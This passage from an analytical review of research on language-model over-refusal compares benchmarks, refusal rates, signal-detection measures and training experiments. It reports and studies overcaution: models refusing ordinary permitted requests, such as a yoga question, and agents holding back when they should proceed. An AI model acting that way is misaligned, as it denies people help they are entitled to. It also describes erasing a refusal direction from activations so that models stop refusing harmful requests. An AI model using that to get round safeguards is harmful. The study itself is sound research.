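*Discern Truth from Falsehood* applies this argument to over-refusal. It describes fine-tuning three models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B, on 20,000 ordinary instructions with helpful answers and 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals, without a reward model or penalties. Safety improved greatly. About three quarters of the smallest model's responses to harmful prompts were judged safe, as were more than 90% of those from the other two. But the models also refused between 21% and 34% of XSTest's safe prompts, which are harmless requests written to resemble harmful ones.

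The researchers also tracked the probability of refusal for three individual requests. In all three models, it rose and fell together for a harmful request about "terminating" disliked people and a harmless one about eliminating jobs at a company. In the smallest model, the probability of refusing even an ordinary request to describe how a hurricane forms reached about 10% in the early and middle phases of training.

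That figure is the total probability of a list of stock refusals for one prompt, so it does not mean that the model refused one ordinary request in ten. The most likely reply could still have been a good description of a hurricane. In the two larger models, the refusal probability for the same prompt fluctuated only slightly. A check on 300 ordinary prompts did find a sharp rise in refusal probability, but again in the smallest model.

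To measure the kernel, the researchers took 25 harmful prompts and 25 contrast prompts from XSTest, and 25 ordinary prompts from the Alpaca dataset. They could not compute the whole matrix, so they approximated it for the first token of the reply, which largely determines whether a model refuses, and for a few of the most likely tokens. They summarised each matrix by its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and divided this by the norm for a prompt compared with itself. The average between harmful and contrast prompts was high at the start of training and stayed high. The researchers attribute this similarity to pretraining and conclude that refusals inevitably spread from one group to the other.

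The measurement supports the argument but leaves several gaps. Röttger and colleagues designed XSTest's harmful prompts to share much of their wording with its safe ones, which accounts for some of the similarity. The similarity that matters for the spread of refusal is between the contrast prompts and the harmful prompts used in training, which came from a different dataset. The measurement is also a norm, so it discards the sign of the effect. It shows that training on one prompt would strongly affect the reply to another, but not that the reply would move towards refusal.

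A further finding is harder to explain. The contrast prompts were more similar to ordinary prompts than ordinary prompts were to one another. Helpful answers spread by the same kernel as refusals, so the 20,000 helpful answers should have protected the contrast prompts. Over many training examples, the total change is approximately

$$\Delta z(x') \approx \eta \sum_i g_i\,K(x', x_i)$$

where $g_i$ is positive for a refusal and negative for a helpful answer. A high kernel value with harmful prompts therefore does not settle which side wins. One possible reason why refusals won is that they tend to open with the same few words, so their effects on the first token add up, whereas helpful answers open in many different ways.

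The best evidence that the kernel matters comes from an intervention. When the researchers first trained the models to separate the two groups of prompts, both kernel similarity and over-refusal fell. A more direct test of the spread would measure each harmless prompt's kernel similarity to the harmful training prompts in advance, then check whether the model later refuses the prompts with the highest values. Without such a ranking, it is too easy to call two requests similar because refusal spread between them.

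### One refusal direction, or several

Research on activations, the numbers that a network computes internally as it reads a request, offers another way to look for a shared source of refusals. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged a model's activations over 128 harmful requests and over 128 harmless ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a vector $r$ that points from harmless requests towards harmful ones. They could then erase that direction from any activation $a$ by computing

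$$a' = a - (a \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r$$

where $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length one. They did this in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Without the direction, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When the researchers added it to the activations instead, the models refused harmless requests too. Gemma 7B declined to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

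If a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal for many requests, training that strengthens it for harmful requests could easily affect others. The training method seems to matter little, since the study found such a direction both in the Qwen and Yi models, which had learned safety by fine-tuning, and in the Gemma and Llama models, which had learned it by preference optimisation. However, developers usually fine-tune a model before optimising it for preferences, so the direction might come from a stage both groups shared.

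Later work suggests that refusal involves more than one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found cones of up to five dimensions whose directions control refusal in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, incomplete questions and harmless requests. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

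Even so, the directions had nearly the same effect when Joad and colleagues added them to a model's activations. On 200 test prompts, each direction made the model refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones, with a similar trade-off. The directions differed more in the style of the refusal than in its frequency. Removing the direction derived from safety refusals nearly eliminated over-refusal, although the models still declined roughly 30–50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. These results fit the similarity view fairly well, because they suggest that over-refusals depend on the same mechanism as justified refusals.

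Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, found a result that fits this view less well. Llama 3.1 8B refused some legitimate tasks involving sensitive text, such as analysing the sentiment of "How to kill a person?". The activations for these refused tasks were grouped by task, among those for the harmless requests that the model had answered. If refusal spreads to whatever lies closest to harmful requests, they should have been near the activations for harmful requests. The direction from answered to refused requests also varied from one task to another, and the average of these directions had a cosine of 0.41 with the direction for harmful requests.

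Erasing the harmful direction cut the model's refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%, but reduced over-refusal by less. Joad and colleagues' near-total success may be due to their choice of prompts. A request to translate a violent sentence differs from a question that merely sounds violent, and the two may cause over-refusal in different ways.

Maskey and colleagues' finding does not refute the similarity view. The prompts for each task shared a template, which probably accounts for much of the distance between groups, and a short move in the right direction might be enough to trigger a refusal. A cosine of 0.41 also means that the refused tasks lay partly in the direction of the harmful requests. But the finding does rule out a simple version of the view, in which overall closeness alone determines whether a model refuses. One of their over-refusal examples asks the model to decode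 a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The decoded text is "whole but though red wine". Neither it nor the encoded version contains an alarming word, so any resemblance to a harmful request must lie in the task.

Closeness in activations also differs from a large kernel, which depends on gradients. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* offers a theorem that dissimilar activations imply a small kernel, which would connect the two. Its proof fails because one step requires the product of two vectors' lengths to be no larger than their inner product, when it is always at least as large.

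### Refusals in models trained to comply

If refusal can come from any stage of training, it may already be present before the stage blamed for it. Some evidence comes from helpful-only models, which developers train to comply with every request, however harmful, mainly to test for dangerous abilities. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, a 2026 study by researchers in the MATS and Anthropic Fellows programmes, found that the helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused harmful prompts despite this training, and that the helpful-only version of Opus 4.5 sometimes did. After complying, the Sonnet model often expressed regret when a user questioned it.

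Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the Claude models' refusals predate the training that was supposed to produce compliance, because the company has not published how it made these models. If it started from models with ordinary safety training, the refusals could be left over from that training. The researchers' own experiments are more informative because they used base models, which had been through pretraining but not the usual training as assistants. After the researchers fine-tuned these models only on harmless maths problems, some of them often refused harmful requests, although nothing in the maths data had taught them to.

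Those refusals must have come from pretraining, and the maths data only brought them out. A likely source is the many chatbot transcripts now on the web that show assistants refusing. A later penalty cannot have created a habit that was already there, though it could change which requests trigger it. The study concerns refusals of *harmful* requests, so it shows that a readiness to refuse can exist without penalties, but not that over-refusal can.

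Compliance also spread in the same experiments. Qwen models trained in English to comply with harmful requests also complied at high rates when the requests were in Chinese. They became less likely to refuse questions about topics that the Chinese government considers sensitive, even though the simplest version of the training contained no such questions. English and Chinese prompts share almost no words, so a habit attached to particular English words could hardly have carried over, and the spread must depend on something closer to meaning.

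The stage of training may still influence how far refusal spreads. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that models complied with more harmless requests when the safety interventions came earlier in pretraining. Perhaps a model trained on refusals early has more time to learn which requests call for them. Whatever the explanation, the result counts against the strictest version of this view, that how or when a model learns to refuse makes no difference.

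### Why training leaves the spread uncorrected

The main objection is that similarity explains where refusal spreads but not why it stays there. Networks routinely learn to give different answers to similar inputs. In Ren's digit experiment, where the network had plenty of both 4s and 9s to learn from, the confusion between similar digits built up during training and then gradually vanished as the network approached its final state.

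Another of Ren's experiments, on a small artificial dataset, shows how the correction happens. Some examples had labels that disagreed with those of their neighbours. During training, the network's prediction for such an example first moved towards the neighbours' label, because there were many similar examples with that label. As the network learned to predict the neighbours correctly, they influenced it less, and the example's own label moved the prediction back. By analogy, the model's response to a harmless "kill" request with a helpful answer in the training data might drift towards refusal and then recover. A request unlike any that has a helpful answer in the training data would not be corrected in this way.

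Pairing the Python request with a helpful answer moves the weight to harmful intent in the three-parameter example, as it did in the earlier toy model with two weights. Refusals of the Python request and of the question about boiling an egg both fall back to 5%, although training never includes the egg question. The kernel between the harmful request and the Python request is still 2. High similarity therefore makes over-refusal likely when training lacks contrast, but training with contrast can prevent it.

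So the similarity view has to be combined with one of the other explanations. Training may have failed to correct the spread because it included too few harmless requests of the right kind, which the cue explanation also assumes. Or it may have included enough of them but penalised needless refusals too weakly to correct it.

If pretraining largely fixes which requests a network treats alike, the similarity view predicts that two copies of the same base model, trained on different random samples of harmful requests, will over-refuse mostly the same harmless requests. Chance cues would differ between the copies, so over-refusals caused by those cues would differ too.

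## Do models react to particular cues, or are they more cautious overall?

A model that refuses many harmless requests may be more cautious overall, or it may be reacting to particular features of those requests. Its refusal rate on harmless requests can't distinguish the two, but researchers can also measure how often it refuses harmful requests, and reword requests to see what changes. The results point to both explanations. Models differ from one another largely in how cautious they are, while features of a request strongly affect which harmless requests a given model refuses. It is still unknown whether any of those features are chance cues.

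### Building and scoring a benchmark

Röttger and colleagues wrote XSTest by hand. Its 250 safe prompts come in ten types of 25 each, including figures of speech, words with a second, harmless meaning, and violent acts in games or films. The researchers then made the smallest edits needed to turn these into 200 clearly unsafe contrasts. A model that refuses everything, or nothing, will fail one half of the test. Every prompt is a single English question, so a good score is weak evidence of how a model behaves in long conversations.

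An overall refusal rate can make a narrow fault look like mild general caution. GPT-4 fully refused 16 of the 250 safe prompts (6.4%), and 13 of those 16 asked for private details of fictional characters, a type that includes a question about James Bond's social security number.

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the work and produced 80,000 prompts. Mixtral, a model with few safety restrictions, wrote harmful requests in ten categories and rewrote each one into five that should be harmless but still sound risky. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro then voted on whether each rewritten request was safe. If they judged it unsafe, another model answered it anyway, and the request stayed in the benchmark if the voters judged the answer safe.

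When checked against expert labels, the voters had wrongly passed 16% of the harmful requests. From this, Cui and colleagues calculate that up to about 1.8% of the prompts that passed the vote could be harmful, or as many as 1,440 of the 80,000. These matter most in OR-Bench-Hard, the smaller set that researchers usually run, which contains a little over 1,000 prompts that at least three leading models rejected. Models are more likely to refuse harmful requests, so selecting for refusals tends to raise the share of mislabelled prompts. Some of the refusals that count against a model on OR-Bench-Hard may therefore be correct.

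The simplest way to score refusals is to search each response for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", but this can misclassify responses. It counted GPT-4's advice on disposing of a dead hamster as a refusal because the answer began with condolences. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, compared phrase matching with a stricter method, in which two AI judges from other companies both had to label a response a refusal. Across 7,664 prompts from ten public benchmarks, GPT-5 mini's refusal rate was 32.8% by phrase matching and 20.9% by the judges, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. Claude Opus 5 declines in a more conversational way, and its rate was 7.0% by phrase matching and 11.5% by the judges.

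An AI judge's verdicts also depend on its instructions. *Refuse without Refusal* reports several verdicts on the same responses from a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. On XSTest's safe prompts, an AI judge counted 81% of the responses as compliant under lenient instructions and 71% under strict ones, while human readers counted 74%. On OKTest, a similar set of prompts, the figures were 75%, 60% and 58%. Under lenient instructions, the judge counted answers as compliant even if they declined and then offered generic suggestions. Changing the instructions can move a measured refusal rate by 10 to 15 percentage points, which is more than the gap between many pairs of models.

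### Current refusal rates

Jordan measured six models in August 2026. The table gives the share of harmless prompts for which the model itself wrote a refusal. FalseReject is a newer set of 1,187 prompts, from 2025.

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
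| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |

XSTest no longer distinguishes these models, but the other two sets do. The table does not count blocks by separate classifiers, which matter mainly for Opus 5. For that model, Anthropic's classifier blocked a further 1.2% of XSTest prompts, 17.4% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts and 13.0% of FalseReject prompts. On OR-Bench-Hard, these blocks made up nearly three quarters of what a user would see as refusals by Opus 5.

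Anthropic's report of very low over-refusal for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 likewise covers only the models, not any safeguards around them. Anthropic says the safeguards around Fable 5.1 mistakenly block less than Fable 5's did at launch, but they still trigger more readily than those around Opus 5.

Refusals are fairly repeatable. Jordan gave each refused prompt, except the harmful ones, to the same model four more times. Depending on the model, 2% to 15% of these prompts got a mixture of refusals and answers. Handling the judges' disagreements more loosely raised this to 22–34%. Either way, most refusals reflect something about the request rather than random variation in sampling.

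Agents appear to hold back more often than chatbots do on XSTest. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tests whether agents proceed with an action or stop when they should. Across 30 model settings, agents held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have proceeded, and proceeded in 1.0% of the cases where they should have stopped.

### Separating caution from discrimination

Signal detection theory describes a decision to refuse with two numbers. Suppose that every request gives the model some evidence of harm, and that the model refuses when the evidence passes a threshold. The amount of evidence varies from request to request, following one bell curve for harmless requests and another, further to the right but equally wide, for harmful ones. If $H$ is the refusal rate on harmful requests and $F$ the rate on harmless requests, then

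$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

The function $z$ turns a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so $z(50\%)$ is 0 and $z(84\%)$ is about 1. Discrimination, $d'$, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, and it measures how well the model separates harmful from harmless requests. The criterion, $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A negative $c$ means the model refuses on weak evidence.

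XSTest provides a worked example. With its original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 99.5% of the unsafe prompts and 38% of the safe ones. The corresponding $z$ values are 2.58 and −0.31, so

$$d' = 2.58 + 0.31 \approx 2.9, \qquad c = -\frac{2.58 - 0.31}{2} \approx -1.1$$

Without the system prompt, the rates were 97.5% and 14%, which give a $d'$ of 3.0 and a $c$ of −0.4. Removing the prompt made the model much less cautious and hardly changed its discrimination. Adding a safety prompt to the unmoderated Mistral 7B changed both measures, lowering $c$ from 1.6 to 0.1 and raising $d'$ from 1.7 to 2.5.

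When a model refuses nearly every harmful prompt, a single response can noticeably change these values. Llama 2 refused 199 of the 200 unsafe prompts, and if it had refused 198, its $d'$ would have been 0.25 lower. If it had refused all 200, $z(H)$ would have been infinite, and neither value could have been calculated without a correction.

The same calculation is possible for the newer models, with the refusal rate on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful prompts, as $H$ and the refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard as $F$. The rates come from Jordan.

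| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.8% | 32.8% | 2.5 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 97.4% | 25.9% | 2.6 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 19.3% | 2.8 | −0.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.9% | 7.0% | 3.1 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 82.1% | 9.9% | 2.2 | 0.2 |

Haiku 4.5 refuses more than three times as many harmless prompts as GPT-5.6 sol but is no worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, so the two models differ mostly in caution. OpenAI's filters blocked some prompts before GPT-5.6 sol could refuse them, so its $d'$, which measures how well it tells the two kinds of prompt apart, is probably a little too low. Gemini 3 Flash refuses fewer harmless prompts than Haiku 4.5 and is better at telling them from harmful ones.

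Opus 5 isn't in the table because its classifier stopped about one prompt in six in both sets. Of the prompts that reached the model, it refused 96.5% of the harmful ones and 7.5% of the harmless ones, which gives a $d'$ of 3.3 and a $c$ of −0.2. If the classifier's blocks count as refusals, $d'$ falls to 2.6 and $c$ to −0.6. The comparison is rough because the classifier may have removed the prompts that were hardest for the model to judge.

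Older data also suggest that models differ mainly in caution. Cui and colleagues ranked 32 models by how many harmful prompts they refused and again by how many harmless prompts they refused, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.89. We would expect this if developers had mostly set different thresholds for refusal on similar evidence.

### Why a cue can look like caution

A low $c$ does not by itself prove general caution, because a harmless cue can also shift the criterion. In the earlier toy model, harmful intent and the word "kill" carried equal weight. The model refused 95% of harmful requests containing "kill" and 50% of harmless ones, which gives a $d'$ of 1.6 and a $c$ of −0.8. When the word was absent, it refused 50% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, which gives the same $d'$ but a $c$ of +0.8.

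The toy model's reaction to the word "kill" can be detected only by calculating $c$ separately for requests with and without it. Someone who tested only requests containing the word would conclude that the model was cautious in general. Someone who tested an equal mix would find that it refused 72.5% of harmful requests and 27.5% of harmless ones, which gives a $d'$ of 1.2 and a $c$ of zero, and would conclude that it was bad at recognising harm.

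XSTest can't provide that comparison, because its safe and unsafe prompts share alarming vocabulary. But its ten prompt types show that caution varies with the kind of request. Without a system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 60% of the safe prompts set in games, sport and similar contexts, but only 4% of those that asked for a definition, such as "What is suicide?". A single threshold for refusing could produce this pattern only if a question about beating a partner at checkers, which the model refused, gave stronger evidence of harm than nearly all the requests for definitions. A simple rule against alarming words can't explain the pattern either, because both types of prompt contain them.

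Weidener and colleagues used a better-matched design for protein research. Each of their 47 sets contains three requests for the same task, which differ mainly in the target protein. One target is an ordinary human protein, one comes from a dangerous pathogen, and one is a toxin or belongs to an organism under the strictest controls. They measure discrimination with Youden's $J$, which equals $H - F$, where $H$ is calculated from requests about the most dangerous targets and $F$ from requests about the human proteins.

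A high refusal rate does not prove good judgement. Grok 4.20 refused 82% of the most dangerous requests and 3% of the harmless ones, while Kimi K2.6 refused 95% of the most dangerous and 92% of the harmless. Grok 4.20 has a $J$ of 0.79 and a $d'$ of about 2.8, compared with 0.04 and about 0.3 for Kimi K2.6. On these prompts, Kimi K2.6 was cautious overall and could barely tell dangerous requests from harmless ones.

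Changes in $J$ between versions of a model are harder to interpret. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, refusals of the harmless requests rose from 33% to 77%, and $J$ fell from 0.67 to 0.23. Weidener and colleagues interpret this as a loss of discrimination. But both versions refused all of the most dangerous requests, so a lower threshold for refusing would have produced the same fall in $J$ even if the model's ability to recognise danger had not changed. The results for individual prompts fit this explanation well. Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had mostly answered, and the reverse never happened.

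The change may have been in a content filter rather than in the model. On a separate set of 15 plainly dangerous prompts, every refusal from Anthropic's models was a block by such a filter.

### Moving the wording away from the harmful request

Xue and colleagues tested more directly what a model had learned to refuse. They took a version of Llama 3 8B that had no safety restrictions and fine-tuned it on harmful requests paired with refusals. They then tested it on refusal triggers, which they extracted from the same requests by removing the harm. They counted a trigger as harmless only if GPT-4o agreed to answer it, and otherwise repeated the extraction.

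GPT-4o also reworded every trigger at three levels. The first changed only the phrasing and kept all the objects, events and actions. The second could drop one of them, and the third could drop any number. At the third level, the request about lawfully opening a filing cabinet to fetch documents became a general question about obtaining documents safely in an office.

The table shows how often the model refused. "Mixed data" means that refusals had a weight of 0.2 in training and helpful answers to harmless requests had a weight of 0.8.

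| Wording | Before training | Mixed data | Refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal trigger | 3.6% | 71.4% | 100% |
| Level 1 | 3.2% | 70.6% | 100% |
| Level 2 | 3.2% | 64.3% | 99.6% |
| Level 3 | 2.0% | 45.4% | 96.4% |

After training on refusals alone, the model refused almost every test request, however far the wording had moved from the original trigger. General caution explains this without any particular cue. After training on mixed data, the model's refusal rate was 26 percentage points lower at the third level than for the original trigger, so something in the content of the requests was contributing to the refusals.

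The first level of rewording, which only rephrased the request, lowered the refusal rate by less than a percentage point, or about two requests in 250. The published example replaced "Explain the steps to" with "Describe the procedure to" but kept the filing cabinet, the documents and the office. Stock phrases such as "Can you help me", which Xue and colleagues suggest as possible triggers, therefore seem to matter little. The larger fall came when the rewording removed things and actions. The model may have learned to refuse requests containing particular nouns, or it may have been responding to the overall meaning, as the similarity view predicts.

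Even at the third level, the model trained on mixed data refused 45% of the requests, compared with 2% before training. Some of this is probably general caution too. After another run that included ordinary harmless data, the same model refused 96% of school maths problems, which have nothing in common with burglary. The rewording test had no set of unrelated requests, so it can't show how much of the 45% depended on the remaining resemblance.

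A repeat of the test on Llama 2 used a different kind of training, in which each refusal followed a short, agreeable opening. After training on mixed data, the model refused 67% of the triggers and 32% of the third-level versions. After training on refusals only, it refused 95% and 62%, so wording could still matter even without helpful answers in the training data. Part of each gap existed before the extra training, when Llama 2 refused 22% of the triggers and 3% of the third-level versions.

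Xue and colleagues also compared activations inside this version of Llama 2. Ordinary questions that the model refused were closer on average to the refusal triggers than those it answered. This again fits the similarity view, though shared words could have caused the closeness in activations.

### Which words matter

Researchers can test individual words by removing them one at a time. *Refuse without Refusal* describes doing this to two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. One had trained on stock refusals followed by reasons, and the other on the reasons alone. The researchers replaced the internal representation of one token with that of a blank space and measured the change in the model's uncertainty about the first token of its reply. Their measure was the entropy,

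$$-\sum_v p(v) \log p(v)$$

where $p(v)$ is the probability of starting with token $v$. A large change means that the missing word had a strong influence on how the reply would begin.

The researchers then inspected the results by hand for 79 prompts from XSTest and 74 from OKTest. In the version trained on stock refusals, a risky word such as "shoot" was the dominant influence in 61% of the XSTest cases and 54% of the OKTest cases. In the version trained on reasons alone, this happened in one of the 153 cases, and the influential words were nearly always those that carried the question's meaning.

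The two versions differed in the same direction in how well they told harmful prompts from safe ones. Both refused 98% of the harmful prompts in a benchmark called AdvBench, but the version trained on stock refusals refused 61% of XSTest's safe prompts, while the other refused 29%. Their $d'$ values are therefore about 1.8 and 2.6. Relying on risky words seems to have come with both greater caution and a poorer ability to recognise harmless requests.

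In about 30% of cases, the words with the most influence on the version trained on stock refusals were neither risky nor informative. These words could be chance cues, which would suggest superstition, or noise in the measurement. Entropy also measures only how uncertain the model is, so a word can change it a lot without making a refusal more likely.

A second experiment in the same study provides the best causal evidence that a word can become a cue. The researchers took 256 harmful requests and the keywords "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". They trained five versions of the model on these requests, one for each keyword. In each version's training data, the stock refusal appeared only in the answers to the roughly 51 requests containing that keyword, and the other answers gave only reasons. They then tested every version on 50 harmless queries for each keyword.

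Each version complied less often than the others on harmless queries containing its own keyword. On queries containing "shoot", the version that had learned to refuse "shoot" requests complied 72% of the time, while the other four complied 88–90% of the time. The gap averaged about 11 percentage points across the five keywords and was smallest for "money", at 6 points. *Refuse without Refusal* instead compares each version with one trained only on reasons, which makes the effect for "money" look much larger, at 24 points. But compliance on "money" queries also fell, to 42%, in the versions that had learned to refuse requests containing a different keyword, so most of that drop was not specific to "money".

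This shows that an arbitrary choice in the training data can make a harmless word more likely to trigger refusal. However, the effect was modest, and the model learned by imitating answers, not from penalties. All five words also already had some connection with harm, while a test of superstition would need a neutral word.

Current models seem to respond more to what a user wants to obtain than to the topic. Jordan took 265 requests that a model had refused on some attempts and answered on others, all of them for something usable, such as instructions, code or a text to send. Rewritten versions asked for an explanation of the same topic. The model answered 263 of the 265 rewritten requests on every attempt. Jordan calculates that only about 29 would have been answered every time if rewriting had made no difference. The rewriting changed the request itself as well as the wording, so the result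 does not rule out cues. But if words related to the topic were enough to trigger refusal, the model should have refused far more of the rewritten requests.

Refusals of protein requests also depended on the task. When the target was a harmless human protein, Anthropic's models refused 84% of requests to design an enzyme but only 10% of requests to predict a structure. If the models had been reacting only to the names of dangerous organisms, they would have refused both kinds of request at similar rates.

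### Do different models refuse the same requests?

Chance cues, like the pigeons' rituals, should differ from one learner to the next. They should differ even between copies of one model trained with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the order of the training data and other arbitrary details. Correlated cues should be the same across models.

Weidener and colleagues provide some of the few figures on how much models' refusals overlap. They recorded which of 141 prompts each model refused and calculated the correlations between models. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6 gave the same majority verdict on every prompt, but models from different companies sometimes had opposite tendencies. GPT-5.5 refused 97% of the requests to write bioinformatics scripts and 57% of those to predict protein structures, while Anthropic's models were more lenient about scripts than about most design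 tasks.

The most extreme contrast, between DeepSeek R1 and the Anthropic models, is less reliable than it looks. R1's list correlated negatively with those of all four Anthropic models, between −0.23 and −0.33, and its refusals were concentrated in scripting. But the measure also counted empty, truncated and off-topic replies as refusals, and these probably account for most of the pattern, since the judges recorded an outright or indirect refusal in fewer than 1% of R1's responses.

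Companies have different policies, training data and filters, so differences between their models' verdicts don't prove that chance was involved. OpenAI may have decided that scripts were a greater risk, or its data may have contained more refusals of them. Identical verdicts from successive versions are just as ambiguous, because Opus 4.5 and 4.6 may share data and their requests passed through the same company's filters.

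Most benchmarks are also poorly suited to finding cues that were penalized by chance, because their prompts all resemble unsafe ones. OR-Bench-Hard narrows the selection further by including only prompts that at least three models refuse.

This filter could hide most refusals caused by chance cues. Suppose that eight models each refuse 5% of harmless prompts because of their own chance cues, independently of one another. About 34% of the prompts would be refused by at least one model, but only about 0.6% would be refused by three or more. If the eight models instead shared a single cue that appeared in 5% of prompts, all of those prompts would pass the filter. The shared cue would then contribute more than eight times as many prompts to the hard set as the chance cues, even though the chance cues affected nearly seven times as many prompts in the full collection. Agreement between models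 on such a set is therefore weak evidence against superstition.

A fair comparison would give ordinary requests, not selected for looking dangerous, to copies of one model that differ only in their random seeds or in the harmful examples they were trained on. No one appears to have published such a comparison. The existing figures show that models share many correlated cues and differ in their overall caution, but not how many refusals come from features that only one model has learned to avoid.

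## Do rare or delayed penalties make over-refusal worse and longer lasting?

Comparing finished models cannot show whether rare or delayed penalties caused their refusals. That would require training copies of one model that differ only in how often, or how soon, harmful answers are penalised, then counting the harmless requests each copy refuses. No published study appears to have done this. The closest experiments vary either the number of refusals a model learns from or the point in a task at which it receives feedback. Most of them do not measure over-refusal.

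The evidence is indirect, but the rarity of penalties alone probably does not make over-refusal worse. Delayed feedback causes agents to make the kind of errors that could lead to over-refusal, though nobody has traced a refusal to one. The best-supported claim is that these penalties make over-refusal last longer, because reinforcement learning has trouble correcting a refusal that the model nearly always gives.

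### Varying the number of refusals

Researchers who varied the number of refusals a model learns from have mostly found that more refusals lead to more over-refusal, the opposite of what we would expect if scarcity were the main cause. In *Refuse without Refusal*, quadrupling the number of safety examples with stock refusals halved compliance with harmless requests. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) found a similar trend without any training, by putting up to 20 examples of refusals into a model's context before giving it ordinary agent tasks. Llama 3.1 8B refused no tasks when given no examples, 5.4% after three examples and 14.8% after 20. The effect varied a good deal between models, and Qwen3-30B never refused more than 0.9%.

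For Llama 3.1 8B, the first three refusal examples added 5.4 percentage points, while going from 10 to 20 added only about two. So a model can become cautious after very few refusals, though further refusals still made this one more cautious.

*MOSAIC* (2026), which trains control tokens that switch on particular kinds of refusal, varied the balance of its training data by adding examples that the model should answer. Once these outnumbered the examples it should refuse, adding more neither reduced nor increased over-refusal much in Llama 3.1 8B, even though refusals became a smaller share of the data. This is mild evidence that making refusals rarer does not worsen over-refusal. But chance cues depend on the number of independent harmful requests, which adding harmless ones does not change.

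None of these experiments used penalties. Also, adding more refusals to the training data both trained the model more towards refusing and gave it a more varied sample of harmful requests. The effect of the extra training could easily hide the effect of the variety.

The planted-cue experiment in *Refuse without Refusal* comes closer to testing the hypothesis. As described earlier, training Llama 3.1 8B on answers containing stock refusals to roughly 51 harmful requests that shared a keyword made it comply less with harmless requests containing that keyword. Compared with versions trained on the other keywords, compliance fell by an average of 14 percentage points in Mistral 7B, 11 points in both Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and 8 points in Qwen2.5 7B. About 50 examples were therefore enough to plant a cue in all four models. The researchers did not try five examples or 500, so the experiment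 doesn't show whether a rarer cue would have a stronger or weaker effect.

Another experiment in the same study produced something that looks more like a superstition, because a polite phrase unrelated to harm led to unhelpful caution. The researchers removed the stock refusals from the training answers, kept the explanations of danger, and put "Thank you for asking!" before each one. Llama 3.1 8B then complied with 44% of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 71% when it was trained on the explanations alone and 39% when they followed a stock refusal. When a user asked how to fix a crack in a pipe, the model thanked the user and recommended a plumber. However, the phrase was part of the answer and appeared in all 256 safety examples, so scarcity had no role in the result.

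The position of the refusal mattered too. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 39% of the safe prompts when the refusal came first in the training answers and 60% when it came last. The other three models also improved, and none of these versions complied with more than 4% of harmful prompts. This suggests that the opening words of an answer strongly influence whether the rest is helpful. However, the position of a refusal in text that a model copies is different from the delay before a penalty.

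### How much a rare penalty weighs

In one respect, GRPO does make rare penalties stronger. Suppose that a model writes $G$ responses to one request. A share $p$ of them go unpenalised and score 1, and the rest score 0. The average score is $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the advantage of a penalised response is

$$A^- = \frac{0-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

and the advantage of an unpenalised one is $A^+ = \sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, derive the same expressions for right and wrong answers to maths problems. For groups of eight, they give these values:

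| Penalised responses | Advantage of each penalised response | Advantage of each unpenalised response | Combined size of the penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.65 | +0.38 | 2.65 |
| 2 | −1.73 | +0.58 | 3.46 |
| 4 | −1.00 | +1.00 | 4.00 |
| 7 | −0.38 | +2.65 | 2.65 |

When only one response in a group is penalised, the penalty on it is 2.65 times as strong as it would be if three others were penalised too. The group's combined penalty is weaker, because fewer responses are penalised.

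Here the penalty is rare among the responses to a single request, whereas the superstition hypothesis concerns penalties that are rare across requests. GRPO calculates advantages separately for each request, so a harmful request with one penalised response in eight produces the same advantages whether such requests make up a tenth of the training data or a ten-thousandth.

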